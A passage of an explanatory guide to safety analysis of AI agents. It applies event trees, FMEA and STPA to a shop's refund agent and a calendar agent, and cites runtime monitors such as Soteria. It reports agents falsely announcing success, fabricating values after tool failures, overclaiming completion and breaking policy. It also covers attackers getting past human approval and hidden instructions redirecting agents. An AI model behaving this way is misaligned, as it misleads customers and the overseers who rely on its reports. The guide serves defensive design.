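The team can use an event tree to estimate how many mistakes will get past the checks. The tree starts from one event and branches at each check, depending on whether the check works.

Suppose the agent wrongly judges 20 of the day's 1,000 claims to be eligible. A validator, here a second model, examines every refund before payment and catches 80% of the errors. Staff then review a random 10% of the refunds, also before payment, and catch every error in that sample. The validator catches 16 errors and leaves four. On average, the reviewers catch 0.4 of those, so the shop pays 3.6 wrong refunds a day:

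1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.10) = 3.6

This calculation works only if the validator catches 80% of the errors that the agent actually makes. Suppose the shop measured that rate on invented wrong refunds, such as late claims and excluded items. If the validator uses the same model as the agent, both may handle those easily but be fooled by an old photograph of a different kettle. The validator might then catch only 30% of the agent's real errors.

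| | Validator catches 80% | Validator catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims wrongly judged eligible | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the validator catches | 16 | 6 |
| Errors left for the reviewers | 4 | 14 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong refunds the shop pays | 3.6 | 12.6 |

At an average of $60, the nine extra refunds a day would cost almost $200,000 a year. To get back to 3.6 by reviewing more refunds, staff would have to examine about 74% of them. At two minutes each, this would take about 25 hours a day, compared with a little over three for the 10% sample.

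The Energy Institute warns of the same error in its own field. In its example, a storage tank overfills if an operator fails to check the space in the tank and then fails to respond to an alarm. Multiplying the two probabilities treats the failures as independent, but the same operator may be responsible for both, so the real risk can be much higher. The Institute advises analysts to look for checks that depend on the same person, team, procedures, tools or training. For an agent, they should also look for checks that depend on the same model, instructions or source of information.

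These percentages are invented, and HSE cautions against giving precise probabilities of human failure without recording the assumptions behind them. The reviewers' accuracy has little effect on the result because their sample is so small. If they catch only 60% of the errors in it, the 3.6 rises to just under 3.8. The tree leaves out honest customers. If the validator wrongly blocks 2% of the other 980 claims, about 20 customers a day will have to wait or argue.

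The 10% sample prevents few wrong refunds, but it can show how well the validator is working. Over 30 days, the reviewers should find about 12 errors if the validator catches 80% of errors, and about 42 if it catches 30%. This works only if they check the original claim and not just the agent's summary.

Replacing the validator with a different company's model may help, but Shi and DiFranzo point out that the new model can still rely on the same incomplete record. In Daniel's case, any model that saw only Maria's order and a photograph of the right kettle would probably have approved the refund. A few lines of ordinary code that compared his email address with hers would have stopped the refund.

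## Listing and ranking the ways each step can fail

The walkthrough produces an unranked list of mistakes from four paths. The team can then use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for failures at every step on the map and score each one to decide what to fix first.

### The worksheet

Each failure mode gets a row with 11 columns, which broadly follow the generic procedure in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025). The first two columns hold the step and its function, meaning what the step should achieve. The function's wording matters because the team will judge failures against it. For example, a final email that makes a false promise fulfils the function "write to the customer" but fails at "tell the customer truthfully whether the shop has paid".

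The next three columns hold the failure mode, its effect and its cause. For steps that use a tool, *AgentDoG* (2026) lists four kinds of failure: the agent gives the right tool the wrong inputs, picks an unsafe tool, uses a harmless tool where it shouldn't, or trusts a tool's output without checking it. The team should trace the effect beyond the step to the person it harms. A failure mode with two causes needs two rows because the remedies will differ. The sixth column holds the existing control, meaning any check the shop already has that could stop the failure before it does harm.

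The scores come next. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence how often the failure happens, and detection how hard it is to catch. Teams commonly score all three from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, so a high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. The shop should write down what the numbers stand for, or one person's 6 will be another's 4. These are invented reference points:

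| Score | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A few minutes' annoyance | About once a month | Checks catch nine in ten before any harm |
| 6 | A customer is misled or loses money | About once a day | Checks catch roughly half |
| 9 | Serious harm that nobody can undo | 20 times a day or more | Checks catch almost none |

The last two columns hold the proposed action and its owner, the person who will carry it out. Here are three invented rows for the refund agent, shown as columns to fit the page. In these examples, a second model screens outgoing emails.

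| Step | Find the order | Report the outcome | Check the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Retrieve the order that the claim is about | Tell the customer truthfully whether the shop has paid | Compare the damage with the claim |
| Failure mode | Retrieves another customer's order | Announces a refund although the payment failed | Overlooks an attached photograph and asks for it again |
| Effect | The email gives a stranger's address to the claimant | The customer counts on money that isn't coming | The customer waits another day |
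| Cause | The customer mistyped the order number | The payment tool returned an empty result instead of an error | The attachment arrived after the agent had started |
| Existing control | The second model, which can't tell whose address it is | The second model, which reads the agent's account of the claim | The second model, which can see most attachments |
| Severity | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Occurrence | 3 | 6 | 9 |
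| Detection | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Action | Return an order only if the sender's email address matches it | Return a clear error, and block refund emails that have no payment number | Start the agent only after all attachments have arrived |
| Owner | Developer of the order tool | Head of finance | Developer of the mail tool |

The version of FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also records an observable signal for each failure. For the second row, the signal would be an email announcing a refund with no matching payment, which an ordinary program can look for.

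### Catalogues of agent failures

A team that starts with an empty worksheet will mostly list failures its members have seen before. Published catalogues can supply others.

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) is based on a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of current and expected agents. Microsoft started with the findings of its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Other departments then reviewed the list of failures, and the team interviewed outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures. It also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias, that agents can make more serious.

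Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after another year of red teaming:

- compromised plugins and other components from outside suppliers
- instructions that quietly redirect the agent's goal
- agents that claim false permissions to one another
- images or screens that carry hidden instructions
- early messages that bias the rest of a session
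- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of how the agent works

Disclosure can cause harm. If the refund agent tells a customer that refunds under $100 need no approval, a thief can use that information to claim $99 and avoid the approval step.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which several agents work together. Its taxonomy, MAST, covers faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. Li and colleagues and *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* instead drew on public records of software problems.

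| Catalogue | Data | Method | Main frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Red teaming, internal review and interviews | Safety or security; new or existing | None published |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 12 months of red teaming deployed agents | Seven categories added to the first version | No figures; attackers most consistently got past human approval |
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks | Experts developed 14 failure modes; a language model labelled the traces | Repeated steps 15.7%; actions that don't match the agent's reasoning 13.2% |
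| Li and colleagues | 1,196 failures from 229 GitHub repositories and 397 from research papers | A human annotator and a language model sorted them into 65 types and settled disagreements | On GitHub, failures of external tools 26.3%; misuse of tools 14.9% |
| *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* | 385 faults sampled from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 repositories | Two researchers developed 34 types from the data | Among root causes, mismatched data formats 28.0%; changes in outside software 21.9% |

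These percentages are shares of the failures or causes that researchers collected, so none of them belongs in the occurrence column. The 26.3% figure, for example, doesn't mean that a tool fails in one claim out of four. Li and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in deployed agents.

The two software studies also depend on somebody noticing the problem. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* used only closed reports and accepted code changes. Data errors made up 22.7% of the symptoms, while agents behaving oddly, often without a crash, made up 6.8%. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had met, which supports the taxonomy's breadth but is little evidence of how often each fault occurs.

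Li and colleagues mapped their failure types to those in MAST and found that 63% of their GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart there, mostly because MAST concentrates on coordination between agents. Their types seem to hold up over time, since 68 of 69 failures from later papers fitted the list. Classification still involves judgement. When a second person labelled 150 of the GitHub failures, agreement on the type was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

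For the refund agent, external tool failures and tool misuse should come first because every payment depends on a tool. The team can add repeated steps and unchecked results from MAST. It can leave out misunderstandings between agents until the shop splits the work among several agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and keep private information, which will be relevant if customers later send their own agents to claim refunds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) adds failures between agents and people, such as a botched handover to staff.

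Li and colleagues also separate failures that the agent caused (51.7% of the GitHub sample) from those that came from outside it (47.5%). This distinction is useful for the cause column. A refund may fail because the agent entered the wrong amount or because the payment service was down, and rewriting the agent's instructions would help only in the first case.

### Why agents are hard to score

Engineers can often look up how frequently a bearing cracks, but they have no table of failure rates for the refund agent. The agent may handle a claim correctly one day and get the same claim wrong the next.

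Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, measured this variation over 220 runs of a system that processed audit documents. One fault in how the parts fit together appeared identically in every run. Findings from checks that compared one run with another had a standard deviation 1.25 times their average. The constant faults also hid smaller ones. When the researchers planted errors in the documents, the results looked the same as without them. The documents were synthetic, and four of the five authors work for one company, Reins AI, so the results may not hold for other systems. Still, it makes sense for the shop to fix the faults that occur in every run before trying to measure the occasional ones.

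A worse problem for the detection column is that a failed agent may confidently report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success. It studied this partly on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps where researchers can check the database afterwards. Among agent designs that explicitly announce completion, 75.8% of the failures were false successes. False successes were more common on easier tasks, which is a concern for a shop whose claims are mostly simple.

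The usual safeguard is to have another model read the trace, but the judges in this study took long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success. A detector that used only the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The failed agents had often read the data without changing anything. The shop can look for the same pattern by checking for a confirmed payment before "we have refunded you" goes out.

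How the tool reports a failure also affects whether the agent reports it honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Agents that were told of the failure reported it honestly. Almost all the fabrication came from tool responses that left the agent to infer the failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut the rate about tenfold. This is why the action in the second row of the worksheet starts with the payment tool.

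Newer models still make false completion claims. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores these claims in the safety documents for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among GPT-5.6's misbehaviour in coding work.

Failure rates can also change when the shop replaces the model. Cemri and colleagues found a different mix of failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, so the particular mix matters less than the difference between them. After an update, the team should clear the occurrence and detection scores of every failure that depends on the model and measure them again. It can usually keep the severity scores, because a stranger who learns Maria's address can do the same harm whichever model sent it. The worksheet should record which model and instructions each score refers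 to.

### Estimating occurrence and detection from trials

To estimate how often the agent will report a failed refund as successful, the shop needs to know how often payments fail and how often the agent misreports a failed payment. The payment provider's records can supply the first number. To get the second, the shop should run trials in which every payment fails, because waiting for real failures would take too long.

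*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the tester fixes the failed result in advance, lets the agent write its final answer, and compares each claim in the answer with what the agent saw. This measures honest reporting separately from the agent's skill at choosing tools or trying again.

Suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 payments fail, and that the agent announces a refund in 30 of 200 trials, or 15%. The expected number of false emails is:

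10 × 0.15 = 1.5 a day

This is close to the reference point for an occurrence score of 6. With 200 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% rate runs from about 11% to 21%. Both ends of that range work out to one or two false emails a day, so more trials would probably not change the score.

The 200 trials should use different claims, since running one claim 200 times measures only how the agent handles that claim. Running a few claims ten times each is also useful. If a claim fails every time, the developers can probably find the cause. If it fails three times in ten, a single successful test would have been weak evidence that the agent handles it reliably.

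When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero. The upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. After 200 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1.5%.

To score detection, the shop can pass the 30 false emails from the trials to the second model that screens outgoing mail. If that model stops 12 of them, it catches 40%, which fits a score of 6. With so few emails, the true catch rate could be from about 25% to 58%.

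Once the payment tool returns a clear error, the shop should repeat the trials. If the agent announces a refund in 3 of 200 trials instead of 30, the expected number of false emails falls to 0.15 a day, or about one a week. The occurrence score drops to 4 or 5, while the severity score stays at 6.

Some occurrence scores should stay blank. The score of 3 for disclosing an address stands for once a month, or about one claim in 30,000. It would take around 90,000 trials without a disclosure to show that the rate is no higher than that, so the 3 is a guess and the team should erase it. Occurrence should also be blank if there is no prototype to test, or if the rate depends on attackers, since a thief who finds a trick that works will use it again. A detection score, however, should be 10 rather than blank if there is no control at all.

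A blank should count as a high score until somebody has evidence for a lower one. If someone writes 5 for "don't know", nobody will be able to distinguish it six months later from a 5 that someone measured. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models estimate the three scores inconsistently and that people need to check them, so asking a model to fill in the blanks doesn't solve the problem.

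### Ranking the failures

The traditional way to rank failures is the risk priority number (RPN), which multiplies the three scores. Keeping the guessed 3 for the moment, the refund agent's rows come out like this:

| Failure | Severity × occurrence × detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a stranger's address to the claimant | 8 × 3 × 9 | 216 |
| Announces a refund that failed | 6 × 6 × 6 | 216 |
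| Asks for a photograph twice | 4 × 9 × 6 | 216 |

By this measure, disclosing where Maria lives is no more urgent than asking Daniel for the same photograph again. The problem is that the scores only show order. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The result also depends heavily on guesses. Changing the team's guess for the first failure from 3 to 4 raises the RPN from 216 to 288.

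Ranking by RPN can even put a catastrophe below an annoyance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns in training to trick its human reviewers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the criticality is extreme. If those ratings are scored 10, 2 and 10, however, the RPN is only 200, lower than that of the repeated request for a photograph.

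Some researchers replace exact scores with fuzzy logic, which uses overlapping grades such as "fairly severe". This can make scoring more consistent, but somebody still has to write the rules for how much severity counts.

A simpler method is to sort by severity and use the other scores only to break ties. The disclosed address then comes first, the false refund second and the photograph last, even if every occurrence score is blank. This suits the design stage, but it can leave a common nuisance at the bottom of the list for a long time. If 20 customers a day wait for no reason, that will eventually cost the shop more than a rare mistake would.

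Boston and colleagues used severity to decide which monitoring findings people should examine. Their rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. This shows how much less people would have to read, but not that the 10,210 findings were safe to leave to automatic tracking.

The car industry uses action-priority tables, which replaced the RPN in a 2019 joint handbook from the American and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA. The table gives each combination of severity, occurrence and detection scores a high, medium or low priority, with severity weighted most and detection least. When the priority is high, the team has to improve the controls or justify in writing why the present ones are adequate.

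The advantage of a table is that people settle the tradeoffs in advance, before anyone has a favourite row to defend. But a table can still put a frequent, moderate failure above a rare, severe one, and a car maker's idea of "frequent" won't suit a shop with 1,000 claims a day. The shop could write a smaller one of its own:

| Severity | Priority |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | High, whatever the other scores |
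| 5–7 | High if occurrence or detection is 6 or more, or blank; otherwise medium |
| 1–4 | Medium if occurrence is 8 or more, or blank; otherwise low |

Under these rules, the disclosed address and the false refund are high priority, and the photograph is medium. The shop could then refuse to deploy the agent until every high-priority row has either a finished action or a signed reason for going ahead without one.

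### Harm when no step has failed

FMEA covers each step thoroughly but is weak on how the steps combine, so it could easily miss the calendar agent's disclosure. The refund agent could cause a similar problem.

Suppose the warehouse sends a replacement whenever the courier reports damage, and records the shipment in its own system. A customer whose kettle arrived cracked also writes to the shop. The agent finds the right order, sees no earlier refund, confirms the damage and refunds $60. The customer now has both a new kettle and the money. The warehouse did its job and the agent followed every rule, so a team looking for ways either could fail would not find this problem.

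*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes from interactions of this kind that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. The team can easily add a row for the double compensation once somebody has thought of it, but working through the steps one at a time gives nobody a reason to think of it.

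## Finding actions that are unsafe although nothing has broken

If the refund agent pays $60 to 50 customers a day who have already received a replacement, the shop gives away $3,000 a day, or more than $1 million a year. The agent's $200 limit and the $20,000 daily cap don't prevent this, because each payment is below the limit and the total is well below the cap.

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for actions that are unsafe even though nothing has broken. It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and find the scenarios that could cause them. A control action is unsafe if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or letting it run for the wrong length of time leads to a hazard.

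### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Leveson and Thomas begin with what each person affected by the system values, and define a loss for each value. The shop's customers want the money they are due, so one loss is that a customer never receives it. The shop wants to stay in business, so another loss is that it pays out money it doesn't owe.

The team then writes down the hazards that could lead to these losses:

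- A customer has received more than the shop owes.
- The shop owes a customer money and nobody is dealing with the claim.
- The order record doesn't match what the shop has paid.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in them, since "the agent makes an unsafe payment" doesn't specify what to prevent. The team should note which losses each hazard can cause, so that it can later rank its findings by how bad those losses are.

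The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing who directs what and which information comes back. A controller is a person, program or agent that takes actions to steer a process. Feedback is the information the controller receives about that process. The controller's process model is its representation of the process's current state, which may be wrong.

The refund agent is a controller because it steers a claim by paying, writing emails and updating the record. Its feedback comes from the order record and the payment service. Its process model is the information about the claim in its context, plus any assumptions from the language model about the rest. The duty manager is also a controller and steers the agent by approving its refunds or suspending it.

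Leveson and Thomas use the Mars Polar Lander to illustrate the harm a wrong process model can cause. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs, the touchdown sensors produced false signals. The software treated these as evidence of a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors would do this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

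To find similar gaps, the team lists what the agent has to do, what it needs to know to do it, and where it could find that information. Suppose the shop has added a fraud check, in which the fraud-scoring agent examines each claim and replies within ten minutes.

| Responsibility | What the agent needs to know | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate each customer only once | Whether anyone has already compensated the customer | Refunds are in the order record, but replacements are only in the warehouse's system, which the agent can't read |
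| Wait for the fraud check | Whether the check on this claim has finished | The fraud-scoring agent's reply |
| Keep the order record correct | Whether the money has left | The payment service's confirmation |

The first row shows the missing feedback. The diagram would also show the warehouse and the refund agent both compensating the same customer without exchanging any information.

### Four kinds of unsafe refund

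In the third step, the team asks when each action would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen. The team then reverses each unsafe action to get a safety constraint, a condition that the system must always satisfy.

| Kind | Unsafe refund | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent doesn't pay although the item arrived damaged and the customer has had no compensation | The agent must pay or pass the claim to staff within three days |
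| Given | The agent pays after the warehouse has sent a replacement | The agent must not pay for an item that the shop has already refunded or replaced |
| Mistimed | The agent pays before the fraud check returns | The agent must not pay until the check on that claim has come back clear |
| Stopped too soon | The money leaves, but the order record never shows it | Every payment must appear in the order record within a minute |

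Each entry has to include the context, because a refund is safe in some situations and unsafe in others. The context should describe the real situation, not the information the agent has about it. An entry such as "The agent pays because it can't see the replacement" assumes one cause, so the team might overlook others.

The last kind applies only to actions that take time. A single call to `issue_refund` finishes almost at once, so the team treats a refund as lasting from the payment until the record is correct. If the team instead analysed `update_record` as a separate action, it would find the same problem under "withheld".

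Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method, so the team assumes that any safeguard might not work and keeps an entry even when a safeguard already exists for it.

Agents have broken rules in the "given" category without visible sign of trouble. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that cancels a reservation that is non-refundable under the policy. The tool accepts any correctly formatted request, so the cancellation succeeds without an error and the agent may report the job as finished. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives an example of unsafe timing. It applied STPA to an AI tool for safety analysts and found that the tool could email a report before validation errors were resolved.

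The team should check the constraints against one another, as it did with the refund rules. If the fraud-scoring agent is down for three days, the agent can't pay on time without breaking the constraint about waiting. It can meet both constraints only by passing the claim to staff, which the first constraint allows.

### Finding the causes

In the fourth step, the team works backwards from each unsafe action to explain how it could happen. Leveson and Thomas group the causes into broken equipment, faulty decision rules, unsafe instructions from another controller, and a wrong process model. They also consider cases where the controller gives the right command but something else fails to carry it out.

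The obvious reason the agent might refund a customer who was already sent a replacement is that it can't see the warehouse's shipments. But connecting the two systems might not prevent the refund. The warehouse may upload its shipment records only at night, or the agent may mistake the replacement for the original delivery. If the agent's instructions never mention replacements, it could also see the shipment and pay anyway.

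The other unsafe refunds have their own scenarios:

- **Withheld:** The agent sends a payment request, receives no reply and treats the customer as paid. Leveson and Thomas describe assuming that an earlier action worked as a common flaw, especially where there is no feedback.
- **Mistimed:** The fraud-scoring agent replies "claim received" and the refund agent treats this as clearance. An attacker could also write "fraud check complete" in the claim.
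- **Stopped too soon:** The agent reaches its limit on the number of steps just after paying.

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing separate causes, such as "late warehouse data", without explaining how events unfold. Suppose the agent checks for a replacement at 1:59 and finds none. The warehouse checks for a refund at 2:00 and finds none. The agent pays the refund at 2:01, and the warehouse ships a replacement kettle at 2:02. The customer gets both, even though each check returned accurate, up-to-date information.

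One solution is to put a single compensation entry in each order record. Whoever compensates the customer must reserve that entry first, and the system allows only one reservation. A team that had written down only "the agent can't see shipments" would probably have connected the two systems and still paid some customers twice.

### From values to rules for the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to the calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment. They first identified the people affected: the user, who deals with the agent directly, and the other attendees of the user's events, who don't. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value hearing about changes promptly, so another loss is a delay in telling them.

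They then considered how the agent could cause these losses, such as by including private information in an email, and which losses were important enough to address. This led to two requirements. First, notification emails must contain only an event's essential details (time, location, title and description) and no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. Second, whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell all the other attendees.

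A language model can try to follow these requirements, but a program can't check whether an email contains "private information" without a more exact definition. Doshi and colleagues therefore turned each requirement into a formal specification:

1. **Data flow:** An event's details are private to anyone who isn't attending it. Information derived from other information is at least as private as its source, though the user can confirm how private something is. No `send_email` call may include data that is private to its recipient.
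2. **Order of actions:** Each `update_event` call must be directly followed by one `send_email` to every attendee.

The first specification replaces a judgement about what is sensitive with a check of who is attending. Bob is attending the work meeting, so the agent can give him its new time, but the email can't mention the medical appointment, which he isn't attending, however harmless its title looks. The disadvantage is that the agent also can't explain that the meeting moved because of a dentist's appointment or a lunch, unless the user agrees.

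Doshi and colleagues use four kinds of rule to enforce the specifications. The refund examples are invented.

| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data can't go into an email | No payment for an item the shop has already replaced |
| Require | One email to each attendee after a change | An entry in the order record after each payment |
| Allow | The first notification to each attendee needs no approval | A refund of up to $100 needs no approval once the fraud check is clear |
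| Confirm | The user decides whether an email may include private information | The duty manager approves refunds over $100 |

They want a program outside the agent to intercept every tool call and apply these rules. The user would answer a question only when a decision could lead to a loss, which should mean fewer interruptions than approving every call.

A program can block an action more easily than it can require one. If the agent tries to pay twice, the program can reject the second payment. If the agent pays and then stops, the program has no call to reject, but the record is still wrong. The shop can solve this by having the payment tool write the record itself. For the three-day deadline, the shop can use a timer that sends unfinished claims to staff.

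### What the formal check covered

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their model includes the steps an agent takes, its tools and the messages between them, with labels for how confidential and trustworthy the data is. They define a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it.

With the rules in place, Alloy searched sequences up to a set length and found no leaks. It still found sequences in which the agent created an event, moved it and told the attendees. This matters because blocking every email would also prevent every leak.

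A search of this kind can't find a problem that takes more steps than its step limit. For the refund agent, breaking the $20,000 daily cap with payments of up to $200 takes at least 101 payments. A search that stopped at ten steps would find no violation even if the developers had forgotten to include the cap. Before choosing the limit, the shop should therefore work out how many steps each violation would need.

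The model also has to match the real tools. If the Alloy model gives `send_email` one recipient but the real tool also copies in a department, the proof doesn't cover the copies. *MANTRA* (2026) uses bounded searches to find mismatches between a set of generated checks and the procedure they came from. It looks for sequences that pass the checks but break the procedure, and for sequences that follow the procedure but fail the checks.

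Getting the labels right is harder. If the calendar service labels the medical appointment "public", the agent can email it to Bob without breaking any rule. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring each tool to supply labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A label could also be "unsure", which would make the agent ask the user. They expect a company's own tools to have reliable labels, but think tools from an open market would need certification or some other reason to trust them.

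Even correct labels are hard to track through a language model. Once the agent has read the whole calendar, any sentence it writes might draw on the medical appointment. If the program treats everything the agent writes from then on as private, it will block the notifications that the second specification requires. It could instead estimate which data influenced each sentence, but then its guarantee depends on that estimate. Hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes avoids much of this problem, provided those events are identified reliably.

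The study is a preliminary demonstration on one narrow agent with three tools. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls. They planned to measure how many risky interactions their process covers, how often it interrupts users and how much it reduces the agent's usefulness. The study is good evidence that a team can turn a privacy concern into rules a program can check, but it doesn't show how well those rules would work in an office.

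### Enforcing rules while an agent runs

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested similar rules on running agents. Its system has the agent write a plan and checks it against the rules before any tool runs. A monitor then checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule.

One of their airline rules requires the agent to check that no flight in a reservation has already been flown before cancelling it. The shop could write its fraud-check constraint in the same form:

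∀ r ∈ Refunds, ∃ f ∈ FraudChecks: f ≺ r ∧ claim(f) = claim(r) ∧ result(f) = clear

This means every refund must come after a fraud check returns a clear result for the same claim. The symbol ≺ means "happened before". The rule includes the claim because otherwise one customer's clear result would allow refunds to everyone else.

Another of their rules requires the refund amount to come from the reservation the agent looked up. A similar rule would stop the refund agent from inventing an amount, but the agent could still refund $95 for a $60 kettle, since the order total of $95 also comes from the order record. To prevent that, the rule would have to require the refund to match the item's price.

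In a study by He and colleagues, four models were tested on 207 airline, retail and computer tasks. No agent using the researchers' system broke a rule. With the other methods, at least 7% of runs in every test included a violation. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules the researchers used to count them. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while checking the results.

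The effect on the agents' work is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 88% of the airline tasks with the system and 64% with only the written policy. It finished 18.6% of the computer tasks with the system and 30.2% without it, but it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it finished without the system.

Checking the plan in advance wasn't enough. In one test with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with unchecked plans broke 13 rules, and those with checked plans broke 10. Only the monitor reduced the number to zero, because an agent can depart from its plan. The shop therefore also needs something to enforce its design-stage constraints after deployment. *MENTOR* (2026) describes another monitor, which also advises the agent on what to do next.

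These monitors can check the order of calls and where data came from, but according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they can't judge what free text means. A monitor can make sure that the refund agent opened the photograph before paying, but not that the photograph shows a cracked kettle. *ToolGuardian* (2026) adds that a fixed rule can still lead to a wrong decision if an exception is missing or a fact is incomplete.

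### The same refund under FMEA and STPA

An FMEA team that started with `issue_refund` would list refunds that go to the wrong customer, are for the wrong amount, are never paid or are paid more than once. That list doesn't include a refund to a customer who also received a replacement.

A team using STPA would start with the hazard that a customer has received more than the shop owes. It would then ask who can cause this, and find that the warehouse can as well as the agent. An FMEA team could also find this if it defined the function of `issue_refund` as "leave the customer compensated exactly once".

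FMEA is more useful than STPA when the payment service pays but reports an error. An STPA team should also find this case when it looks for causes, but only the FMEA worksheet would include an estimate of how often it happens.

Leveson and Thomas claim that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus others. Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, so the claim needs independent support. The shop could reasonably use STPA for payments and emails, where combinations of correct steps can do lasting harm, and FMEA for individual tools.

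### Objections to STPA

One objection to STPA is that it takes too much work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls it labour-intensive, and *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that an extended version for machine learning identified more hazards but was more complex and took longer. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA costs much less than older methods. However, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) found that 21 students took longer with STPA than with FMEA but identified more safety requirements.

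The work is manageable for a small agent. The refund agent has three actions that change something, and checking each for four kinds of unsafe action gives 12 questions. At 20 minutes each, a first pass would take four hours. Finding the causes will take longer, so the team can begin with the hazards that lead to the worst losses. He et al. needed a few hours to write and check the 24 to 41 rules for each set of tasks, but they started from written policies and didn't have to discover the hazards.

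The results also depend on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas say that their four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but that claim covers only the categories, and somebody still has to think of the context "after the warehouse has sent a replacement". If the team leaves the warehouse out of the diagram, STPA will probably miss the double compensation, just as FMEA did. The diagram makes the omission easier for someone else to notice, so the shop should show it to warehouse and finance staff before relying on it.

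STPA gives no probabilities, which can make it hard to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas reply that software doesn't fail at random the way a worn part does, and that people are bad at estimating rare events. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would release gas once in ten million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

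This is a good reason to distrust invented probabilities, but the shop still has to prioritize because its budget is limited. As with the failure worksheet, it can rank the constraints by severity and break ties with measured rates. If the warehouse's records show that 50 customers a day receive both a refund and a replacement, the shop should use that number.

The objection about general-purpose agents is the hardest to answer. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for one with a wide range of tasks. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, also began with one use, answering questions about military planning orders. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), researchers recently began applying STPA to the most advanced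 AI systems, so the breadth of a system doesn't rule out using STPA.

For a general assistant, a team can still list losses such as leaked secrets or deleted files, and block some actions outright, but it can't list every context in which sending a file or running a command would be unsafe. Bellay and colleagues point out that several innocent-looking tasks can add up to a cyberattack, and the team may be unable to know which tasks a user will combine. A company with such an assistant would do better to divide it into narrower agents with fewer tools, and analyse each one and how they can affect one another.

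## Tracing how one failure spreads to connected systems

The team's map of the refund agent stops at the systems that first receive its output. In later steps, the team found several ways that output could be wrong, such as the false note in Maria's order record. The team now has to trace these errors beyond the map and find out how they affect other systems. A cascade is a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it.

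### Drawing the dependency map

A dependency map shows every system that a failure of the agent could reach, with an arrow for each route. The team can find the routes by asking which systems read what the agent writes, which act on its messages, and which use the same model, data or credentials. Systems that share only a model with the agent are easy to leave out because they exchange no information with it.

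Suppose the refund agent, the fraud-scoring agent and the model that screens outgoing emails all run on the same language model. The map would then include these links:

| Connected system | Link to the refund agent | What could cross the link |
|---|---|---|
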